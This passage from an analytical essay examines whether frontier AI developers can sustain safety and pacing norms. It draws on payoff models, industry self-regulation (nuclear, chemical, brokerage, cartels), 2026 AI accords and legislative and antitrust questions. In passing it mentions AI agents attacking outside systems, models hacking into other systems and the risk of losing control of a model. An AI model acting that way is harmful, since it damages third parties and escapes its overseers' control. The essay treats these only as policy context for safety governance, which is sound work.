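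Refusing computing capacity would hurt far more, because a developer can't train a large model without it. But suppliers have little reason to refuse, because they would lose revenue immediately while everyone would share the benefit of a safer industry. A cloud company that had invested in the offender would also damage its own investment. Suppliers could share this cost by refusing together, though they might then have to justify this to competition authorities. The Pentagon case also shows that a customer can use the same sanction against a company that exercises restraint. The effect on that company resembles the effect of antisocial punishment in the experiments.

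Accusing a rival takes little effort, but companies have reasons to leave it to others. Amodei, whose own company had had milder incidents, did not single out OpenAI over its agents' attacks on outside systems. This was probably fair, and it may also have encouraged others to report incidents honestly. But it illustrates why companies with comparable records will seldom accuse each other, since the accused could respond by bringing up the accuser's own incidents.

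A common fund for investigations would deal with several of these problems. Developers could pay into it before any breach, the fund's staff could make the accusation, and missed contributions would be easy to see. Anthropic's stated preference for pooled or government funding of evaluators is consistent with this approach. However, the fund would cover only the detection of breaches unless its members also agreed on a penalty. It would have no power over companies that never joined, and only a law could compel them.

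### Why the threat to race again is weak

The remaining sanction, which every developer can impose alone, is the grim trigger, a threat to race forever after a breach. This threat is credible between developers that can't talk to each other, but real developers can. After a breach, both would be better off agreeing not to race and developing carefully again, so a developer that expects this has little reason to fear the threat.

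A shared hazard makes the problem worse. This example keeps the original payoffs (3 each for mutual care, 5 and 0 if one races alone, 1 each if both race) and a continuation weight of 0.9, but adds a 5 percent chance, in every round in which anyone races, of a disaster that wipes out that round's payoffs and everything after it. Permanent care is worth 30 to each developer, and permanent racing is worth 6.6, down from 10 without the hazard. The table shows what happens if one developer races for a single round and no disaster follows.

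| Response to the breach | Victim's payoff from then on | Offender's payoff from then on | Offender's total, counted from the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race forever | 6.6 | 6.6 | 10.4 |
| Both return to care at once | 30 | 30 | 30.4 |
| The victim races for one round while the offender is careful, then both are careful | 30.4 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| The offender pays damages of 1, then both are careful | 31 | 29 | 29.5 |

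A developer that keeps the norm gets 30, so the threat of permanent racing would easily deter a breach if the offender believed it. But a victim that carried out the threat would lose more than three quarters of what it could still have and face a 40 percent chance of disaster within ten rounds. If the offender expects forgiveness instead, a breach leaves it slightly better off.

The last two responses work better because each deters the breach and leaves the victim better off than forgiving would. The victim therefore has no reason to negotiate the punishment away, so the agreement is what game theorists call renegotiation-proof. Letting the victim race for a round still exposes everyone, including the public, to another 5 percent chance of disaster. Damages add no such risk, and in this example anything above about 0.47 would be enough. The offender will pay them only if refusing would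 leave it worse off, for instance because the other members would exclude it or a court would enforce the debt.

If both developers estimate the hazard at more than about 6 percent per round, even a forgiven breach is no longer worthwhile, and they hardly need the threat of racing to deter one. Deterrence is harder when they disagree. Suppose one developer puts the hazard at 1 percent and its rival at 10 percent. The confident developer expects a forgiven breach to be worth 31.7, so it is more tempted than before. The worried one values permanent racing at only 4.7, and by its own estimate it would lose even by racing alone for a single round. Its threat to race is therefore least believable against the rival it most needs to deter, so it has to rely on damages, exclusion or an outside authority.

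## What self-regulation has achieved in other industries

Damages and exclusion deter a breach only if the members of an industry can agree that a breach has happened and what the penalty should be. An institution, meaning a lasting body or set of rules, settles these questions in advance by specifying who sets standards, who checks compliance and who punishes breaches. A self-regulatory body is an institution that an industry runs or funds for its own members.

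Without a shared institution, each developer has to judge its rivals alone. One might treat a postponed safety test as a breach while another considers it routine, and a common standard settles which it is. Inspectors who visit every member can compare them on the same terms. An arbitrator gives everyone the same verdict, so outsiders can tell a justified sanction from a new breach. A fixed scale of penalties makes it harder for victims to punish too harshly in anger, or to let an offender off because punishing is inconvenient.

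### Shared forests and pastures

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that share pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation water. Many scholars had assumed that such communities would ruin the resource unless a government took control or divided it into private property. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) credits her in particular with changing that view. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared arrangements that had lasted for generations with others that had failed, and derived eight design principles from them.

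| Principle | What it requires | Dependence on a small, stable group |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends | High, because members must be able to keep newcomers out |
| Proportion | Rules suit local conditions, and those who take more contribute more | Low |
| Collective choice | Most people affected by the rules can help change them | High |
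| Monitoring | Monitors are users themselves or answer to them | High |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties rise with the seriousness of the offence and with repetition | High, because the offender must still be there for the next penalty |
| Conflict resolution | Members have a cheap, quick way to settle disputes | Low |
| Right to organise | The government lets users make their own rules | Low |
| Nested layers | Small groups combine into larger ones | Low, since this principle is meant for large systems |

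In one of Ostrom's cases, three Japanese villages, Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanoka, shared mountain forests and meadows and hired young men as detectives to patrol them on horseback. A detective who caught someone in a minor offence could demand cash and saké on the spot, which usually ended the matter. For a serious offence, the village kept the illegal harvest and confiscated the offender's tools and horse until he paid a fine. It could also ostracise him and, as a last resort, banish him. A former detective remembered finding thirty people, some from leading families, cutting poles before the permitted day because they needed the poles to save their crops. Their only penalty was a donation to the village school.

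A mild first penalty works in a village because the offender will still be there next year and the damage is small. It suits frontier developers less well. A fine could deal with a late safety report, but a developer that secretly trains a far more capable model may gain a permanent lead or cause a disaster. Frontier developers are about as few as the households in a small hamlet, but they can't keep others from entering the field.

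According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information*, Ostrom also found that users usually monitor and enforce rules better than outsiders do, but research on the chemical industry found nearly the opposite.

### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Share prices fell across the electric utility industry, even for companies with no connection to the plant. By the end of the year, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its first chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", and the political scientist Joseph Rees titled his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Under US law, if the damages from an accident exceed the reactor's own insurance, the owners of all the other reactors must help pay them, with a limit of more than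 $100 million per reactor.

INPO regularly sends teams to evaluate each plant. It also accredits training programmes, analyses incidents and helps plants in difficulty, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator. INPO has 300 permanent staff and about 60 on loan from the industry, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026). Plant managers therefore face inspectors who know how to run a plant. Once a year, INPO shows the chief executives a ranking of all plants in a closed session, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The utilities' mutual insurer also considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so utilities pay more for insurance if their plants are rated poorly.

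Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years before the NRC learned in 1987 that operators were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO sent the owner a scathing letter early in 1988, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

US reactors ran about 60 percent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 percent of the time in the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The article attributes the success of the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to the involvement of chief executives and to critical but private peer review, and plays down federal authority and penalties. Rees, who calls the regulator a "gorilla in the closet", gives it more credit.

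The figures can't settle this disagreement. Running time is only an indirect measure of safety, and it also rose because owners merged and electricity markets gave them stronger reasons to keep plants running. Every US nuclear utility joined INPO, so the good record can't be due to careful companies joining while careless ones stayed out. But that also leaves no non-members to compare them with.

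Two features of the nuclear power industry made INPO's work easier than it would be among AI developers. Most of the utilities had regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so a company lost little by teaching another how to avoid accidents. And a plant that avoids breakdowns and shutdowns earns more, so much of INPO's advice paid for itself. A developer that postpones a training run gains nothing comparable to offset the delay unless its rivals wait too.

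INPO's secrecy makes operators more candid with its inspectors, but it also means the public has to trust both the institute and the regulator. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold INPO's incident reports from a campaign group. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had given in to industry pressure and "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". POGO is a watchdog group and chose its quotations to make a case, but the danger is real, because a capable self-regulatory body can give the government a reason to stop overseeing the industry.

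### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public trust in the chemical industry kept falling, and in the late 1980s its main US trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to join. Its six codes contained more than a hundred management practices but set no targets for cutting pollution. Companies graded their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but never did.

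King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, evaluated the programme using data from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They could compare members with non-members because US plants must report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency whether or not they belong to the association. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, calculated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant on the difference between this figure and its actual emissions.

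Companies that joined were dirtier than others in the same line of business, perhaps because they had more to gain from the programme's reputation. They then improved more slowly than non-members, though this result lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half, but members improved no faster after the programme began than before, while other companies began improving faster. King and Lenox suggest that public attention may have shifted to companies outside the programme.

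Comparing members with non-members can mislead if companies that expect trouble are more likely to join. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to correct for this by using factors that affect whether a company joins but should not directly affect a given plant's pollution, such as the characteristics of the company's other plants. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent.

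The same two economists found a much better result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69 percent reduction. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave an estimate of only 0.66. Companies may have had more reason to take the safety codes seriously, since an explosion destroys their own equipment and makes the news, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions.

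In 2005 the association began to require certification by outside auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing goals but did not require any particular level of emissions, so a company could pass without polluting less.

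Government rules also came to cover more of the programme's original requirements, rising from 13 percent in 1988 to 75 percent in 2002, according to an early draft of the certification study (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Certification could therefore add less than it might have earlier. The draft reports some signs of an effect in 2009 and 2010, which might mean that audits take years to work.

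Responsible Care seems to have protected the chemical industry's reputation without making its members pollute less. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to the others after Bhopal than before, and that this harm shrank once the programme existed. King and Lenox think the programme could do this because its members were protecting a shared reputation rather than a shared resource. A chemical company can improve its image without cleaning up, whereas fishermen who overfish run out of fish whatever the public believes. King and Lenox therefore suggest that an industry like this needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", unlike the resource users Ostrom studied, who had their own reasons to watch one another.

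AI developers share a reputation and a real hazard. A standards body could limit how much one company's accident hurts the others' reputations without making another accident less likely.

### Brokers and a power to expel

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) polices brokerage firms in the United States and is the model for a body that AI developers planned in 2026. It is a private organisation funded largely by its members, but the law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public to belong. FINRA writes rules and examines firms, and its hearing panels can fine, suspend or expel them. Its published guidelines recommend a range of penalties for each type of violation and harsher ones for repeat offenders, which broadly fits Ostrom's principles. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and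 hears appeals, which can then go to the federal courts.

Expulsion is a much stronger sanction in the securities industry than in the chemical industry. A company that left Responsible Care could go on making chemicals, but a firm that FINRA expels generally has to stop dealing with the public. Bad firms also can't avoid FINRA's rules by declining to join.

Misconduct is still common among US financial advisers. In a 2019 study, Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's public records to track advisers from 2005 to 2015. Seven percent had a record of misconduct, and these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half lost their jobs after an offence, but other firms hired many of them. The study does not show how much misconduct there would have been without FINRA, because no comparable group of brokers is outside its authority.

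A self-regulatory body with strong powers may also hesitate to use them on its most influential members. In 1994 two economists found in public price data that dealers in many Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The dealers belonged to FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, which was supposed to police them. Two years later the SEC censured the association for failing to do so, and under that pressure the association moved its regulatory work into a separate subsidiary.

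Courts may limit what a private body can do alone. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage in a fast-track proceeding before the SEC had reviewed the case. The firm would probably have gone out of business before it could appeal, and the court doubted that a private organisation could have that power without government review.

### How long cartels last

Price cartels have to hide from the government and can't ask a court to enforce their agreements, so they are a hard test of whether rivals can restrain themselves. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) examined 81 international cartels that US or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7, and just under ten percent lasted two years or less.

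Antitrust authorities ended almost 80 percent of these cartels, although some were already failing when a member confessed in return for leniency. Cheating was the main cause of collapse in only six, and many others tolerated some cheating for years. New competitors ended several more. Chinese producers raised their share of the world market for vitamin B6 from 3 percent in 1991 to 48 percent in 1993, after which the cartel disbanded.

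Four fifths of the cartels exchanged data on sales, production or prices, which helped them tell cheating from bad luck. A third had agreed in advance how to compensate members whose sales fell short. In the vitamin A cartel, a company that had sold much more than its quota by the end of the year had to buy vitamins from the others. Cartels with such compensation schemes were significantly less likely to collapse on their own. About a fifth of the cartels retaliated against cheats, and these were significantly more likely to collapse on their own. Retaliation may have destroyed some of them, but others probably retaliated because they were already collapsing. Either way, the result fits the earlier calculation in which damages preserved cooperation better than a return to racing.

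The theory of repeated games predicts that impatient members will break an agreement first. Levenstein and Suslow found support for this in an international sample of cartels, which were more likely to break up if a member earned too little to cover its interest payments. Short-term market interest rates made no significant difference in that sample, but in their later study of more than 500 US cartels, *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (2015), break-ups were more likely when real interest rates were high. The number of members had no detectable effect in the international sample, perhaps because many of the large cartels relied on trade associations to organise them.

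These durations cover only cartels that the authorities caught. Levenstein and Suslow point out that very short cartels may end before anyone notices them, which would make the average too high. Undiscovered cartels might be shorter or longer.

Cartels show that companies can cooperate for years without a legal contract, but their kind of restraint is easier to sustain than pacing. Cartel members get higher prices as soon as they start, and a member that sells too much can make up for it by buying from the others. A developer that gains six months on its rivals can't directly return that lead. It could perhaps share its methods or computing capacity, but sharing methods might speed up everyone's research, which pacing is meant to prevent.

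### Testing the likely conditions for success

A shared fate gives companies a reason to care about each other's conduct, but it is not enough to produce a strong institution. Chemical companies had this reason after Bhopal, as nuclear companies did after Three Mile Island, but they created a much weaker institution than INPO. The oil industry did not build an equivalent of INPO even after the *Exxon Valdez* spill in 1989, when an executive of the oil company Amoco complained that the public was judging his company by Exxon's conduct. In 2010, after the *Deepwater Horizon* blowout, Claims Journal was still presenting INPO as a model that oil companies might copy. A shared fate may also seem more important than it is because researchers study the institutions that followed accidents more often than the accidents that no institution followed.

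The power to expel members is similarly limited. The chemical association had it on paper, whereas INPO has relied mostly on executives' pride, insurance and the regulator. A sanction's effect depends on how much an offender would lose and whether it believes the threat. If membership is voluntary, a credible threat also changes who joins. Careful companies may join because they expect to comply, and the body will then look effective even if it changes nobody's behaviour. A lenient body can attract careless companies, as Responsible Care apparently did. Compulsory membership, as in FINRA's case, avoids both problems but requires a law.

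Outside inspection failed to improve Responsible Care, while INPO's inspectors come largely from within the industry. INPO's inspections probably work better because they judge how well a plant runs, and bad results reach the chief executive's peers and the insurer. Responsible Care's auditors mainly confirmed that a company had the required procedures. For AI developers, this suggests that certifying that a safety framework exists will achieve little unless someone also checks what the company did when a model crossed one of the framework's thresholds.

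Public regulators backed both INPO and FINRA. The NRC could act on what INPO found, and according to King and Lenox, INPO twice chose to show the NRC its own assessment of a plant. FINRA's rules and penalties are part of a legal system that the SEC supervises. Chemical companies also had powerful regulators, but Responsible Care's self-assessments were not connected to enforcement in this way. Its members cut their pollution no faster than the rest of the industry, although they may have had fewer accidents.

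No public authority has comparable power over both American and Chinese AI developers, but peer inspection can operate in both countries. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an international counterpart to INPO. Its Atlanta centre now works with plants in the United States and some in China. But those plants sell electricity in different countries, so an operator that admits foreign inspectors does not risk revealing its secrets to a competitor.

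## Pledges, accords and competition law among AI developers

By December 2026 the leading AI developers had joined three collective arrangements on safety and were planning a fourth. None had inspectors comparable to INPO's or a legal power like FINRA's to bar a firm from its industry.

| Arrangement | Who sets the rules | Who checks | Cost of a breach | Who is outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Member companies | No independent inspector | Perhaps membership, though no expulsion is known | Chinese developers, among others |
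| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (29 September 2026) | Six companies, with the White House | Each company's own auditor and board | Embarrassment | Microsoft and the Chinese developers, among others |
| Paris call (November 2026) | Six governments and ten companies | Some independent testing | Unclear | The US and Chinese governments, Google, Meta |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first | Accredited auditors, perhaps the authority itself | Undecided | Meta and many open-model developers at first |

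OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers involved in all four. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety and thinks each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). He could still sign the Accord, because it asks for very little coordination.

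### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the Accord with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The head of Microsoft attended but did not sign. The document's full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Some commentary, including Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), refers to the same document by only the second half of its title, which makes it look like a separate agreement.

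IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of the accord's text. Each company promises four layers of control. First, it monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and tries to keep them from hacking into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. Finally, an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

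All four layers operate within individual companies, and the Accord makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each auditor reports to the board of the company that hired it, so rivals may never learn the findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord also names no common auditor and no single testing method, so two companies could pass their audits after very different tests. In Bicchieri's terms, the Accord does little to create the empirical expectation that others are complying, and it resembles six private company policies more than a cooperative norm.

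The Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and those meetings could produce a common rule. The steps are voluntary for now, though the text says it may make sense to turn them into law over time. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine. He showed no interest in pacing development, saying at the signing that "whoever wins super intelligence wins". The Accord sets no limit on speed, which is its main weakness under Gan's model.

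On 3 December officials and the companies added dates. By the end of 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they "will aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance. The dates make some breaches easy to see, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor, but they don't help anyone judge how thorough the audit is, a gap that the chemical industry's certification also had.

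### The Paris call and the planned authority

The Paris call for AI safety and security goes further. BetaKit reports that the governments of Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed it in November 2026 with ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut down their systems when something goes wrong. All signatories are to disclose frontier models' capabilities and risks and develop common technical standards. Early warnings and common standards would give rivals some of the information that companies do not share under the Accord. However, BetaKit notes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, did not sign.

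The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as it was provisionally named, was still only a plan in early December. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) described FINRA as the model. Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave the target as the end of the year or early 2027. There had been news about candidates for the body's top jobs, but no credible report of a launch.

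The companies had first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of the same reporting, attributes the failure to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told the three companies to agree on industry standards before the government did more. Zuckerberg and Huang both signed the voluntary Accord a few days after these reports.

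The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and spell out what the companies' existing safety pledges require. Clarifying the pledges may be the most useful of these tasks for a cooperative norm, because developers can't hold each other to a promise they interpret differently. The planners had not decided whether the authority would run tests itself or how it would divide the work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that already tests some models.

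They had not settled who could join, either. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models (models that anyone can download) would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations, but that the authority's standards might apply to them once their models were capable enough. The authority could not make them comply without a law. Its enforcement powers over its own members were also unsettled, so it resembles FINRA more in its design than in its power to enforce rules. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and told reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new one.

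Finding an independent scientific adviser could also be difficult, because few people understand frontier models well enough to do the job, and many of those who do already work with the companies or evaluate their models. The candidates included Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. If Barnes took the post, the authority might have to accredit her own organisation.

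### Slowing down alone

Two companies also slowed down without an agreement. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September. Stan reports that on 23 September Sam Altman promised the UN Security Council a slower pace and argued for national and global safety standards.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if that work fell short by January. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others, while smaller-scale research continued.

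Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, so that its researchers can study the model before using it to help build its successor. Safety and security research is exempt, and the company can keep using older models for capability research, so the rule delays only the speedup from the new model.

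The longer delay probably has little effect. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). A six-week delay can have so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues and its rivals keep training. In Gan's model, too, one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, and Anthropic's step is far smaller than the one Gan models.

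Outsiders also have trouble confirming that the delay happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the training start. Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. But the same critic found a reason to believe that there was some delay. The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, filed on 26 October, disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement to investors carries legal risk. The prospectus listed the delay among the company's risk factors, with a warning that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, five weeks before Amodei publicly presented the delay as leadership.

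How much a developer loses by showing restraint is hard to measure from its share price. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason. Amodei's estimate for an earlier decision is more informative. He wrote in October that holding back the model Mythos from February to June had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

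A company might slow down alone because it fears theft or an accident that would hurt its own business, because it thinks the shared hazard is high enough to justify slowing down regardless of what rivals do, or because it hopes rivals will follow. Only a company with the last motive is trying to start a norm. OpenAI and Anthropic both explained their slowdowns by their own safety and security work, which fits the first two motives at least as well as the third. If either was also trying to reassure its rival, the slowdown was a poor signal, because the rival could not see that a training run had not started.

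### Promises that depend on rivals

In June 2026 Anthropic's research institute said it expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). This conditional promise protects Anthropic from being the only careful company, the outcome that had a payoff of 0 in the earlier games. But if every developer waits for another to start, none will. Tech Trenches called it a pledge that Anthropic never has to keep, because one of its rivals will always refuse. By that standard the November delay was an improvement, since Anthropic did not wait for anyone.

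Some safety policies have also let a company relax its own requirements in response to a rival's conduct. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 allowed something similar, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to the risk once a rival had gone ahead.

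Such a clause can support cooperation in the same way as strategies in repeated games. A developer that may relax its safeguards when a rival drops its own has less to lose by starting out careful, and the rival knows that cheating will bring only a short advantage. OpenAI's four conditions also make the response milder than a grim trigger. If every developer kept to them, standards could fall towards those of the least careful company but not below.

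Each company judges its rivals for itself, so it can use the same clause as an excuse to relax its safeguards. Companies are also likely to misjudge each other. Suppose six developers have such a clause, and each has a 5 percent chance per year of appearing careless when it is not. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 26 percent. A company that relaxes its safeguards in response to a false alarm gives the other five a real reason to relax theirs.

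Anthropic's argument about small additions to risk is sound for some dangers and weak for others. If a rival has already released a model that helps amateurs make a weapon, a second one may add little risk. But if the danger is that a company loses control of its own system, each careless company adds a new chance of disaster. A policy with such a clause should therefore name the dangers it covers, and an outside body should decide whether a rival has met the condition.

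In the Assist Clause of its charter, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The clause would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. But Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) notes that the charter doesn't define a safety-conscious project or how close to success it must be, so OpenAI could always conclude that no rival qualifies.

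### Legislation and shared standards

Amodei proposes a law to address these weaknesses. He wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. His five principles would apply to companies with models at or near the frontier, and Anthropic already follows a weaker version of each.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does voluntarily |
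|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Reports at release, at the start of training and at first internal use; disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports |
| Testing and audits | Tests by the government or accredited third parties, with power to block release, training or internal use | Lets outside groups test some models |
| Embedded evaluators | Access close to an employee's | Admits METR and others |
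| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps build the next, which the regulator could extend | Waits 14 days |
| Standards that rise with capability | Power to stop training or deployment if safeguards fall short | Delayed one training run |

A law would apply even to companies that had promised nothing, and it would spare rivals the burden of punishing them. The longer waiting period would also make a small lead grow more slowly. A developer that had to wait three months before using its best model to build the next one would gain less from being ahead, and its rivals and the regulator would have more time to notice a breach.

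Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he wants companies that comply with it to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Liability matters because it also covers conduct that legislators did not foresee. It can't replace regulation, since no company could pay for the damage from a large enough disaster.

Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with most of this but doubts that the reporting rules would be effective. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that a company could satisfy the letter of a reporting law with little effort. He cites Anthropic itself, which wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps another as its real policy. This objection is weaker against the waiting period and the power to stop training, because neither depends on how candidly a company describes itself.

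OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's essay. OpenAI wants common standards so that more careful companies don't fall behind. It goes further than Amodei by proposing limits on how far even perfectly aligned AI may exceed human intelligence. OpenAI argues that people may be unable to control something they can't understand. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. At the first capability threshold, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what their models do.

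The statement leaves open who would set the thresholds and who would stop a company that crossed one. Altman has welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI does not need to wait for them, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei also wants companies to set standards while legislators work, because laws take time. The two are close on what to do first but differ more on how much the companies can lawfully do together.

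### How US law separates cooperation from collusion

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust law of 1890, prohibits any "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade", so a plaintiff must show an agreement. A company that decides on its own to slow its AI development does not violate Section 1, whatever the effect on its customers.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason. The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then point to a benefit for competition, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefit. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, which means the court condemns them without hearing any justification. These include price fixing and, usually, agreements to limit output. The government can prosecute such agreements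 as crimes.

An agreement to share safety findings is the easiest kind for developers to defend. Suppose OpenAI tells Anthropic about a way to trick models into ignoring their safeguards. Both companies can fix their products and still compete on everything else, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason and find little harm. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies took a similar view of sharing technical information on cyberattacks. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, their statement covered threat signatures and defensive measures, but not prices, output, costs, customers or strategic plans. By that standard, developers can safely share a warning about a vulnerability, but probably not the date of their next training run.

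Congress went further in 2015 by exempting the exchange of cyber threat information from antitrust liability. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that this exemption already covers parts of AI safety research, but he recommends an explicit one because companies can't be sure. This uncertainty may already have limited cooperation. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public, and Felstead suspects this was partly because they feared regulators.

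Shared tests are also likely to come under the rule of reason. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that treatment for qualifying joint research and can limit damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount. Developers could plausibly use it to build shared tests. The main danger is that participants design a test to keep a competitor out. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused antitrust immunity to a maker of steel electrical conduit that, with its allies, had packed a standards association's meeting with new members to vote down a plastic alternative. AI developers would run a similar risk if they wrote a standard that only their own way of building models could meet.

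If a failed test obliges every member to stop, the agreement limits what the companies produce, and the joint research statute expressly excludes agreements that restrict output.

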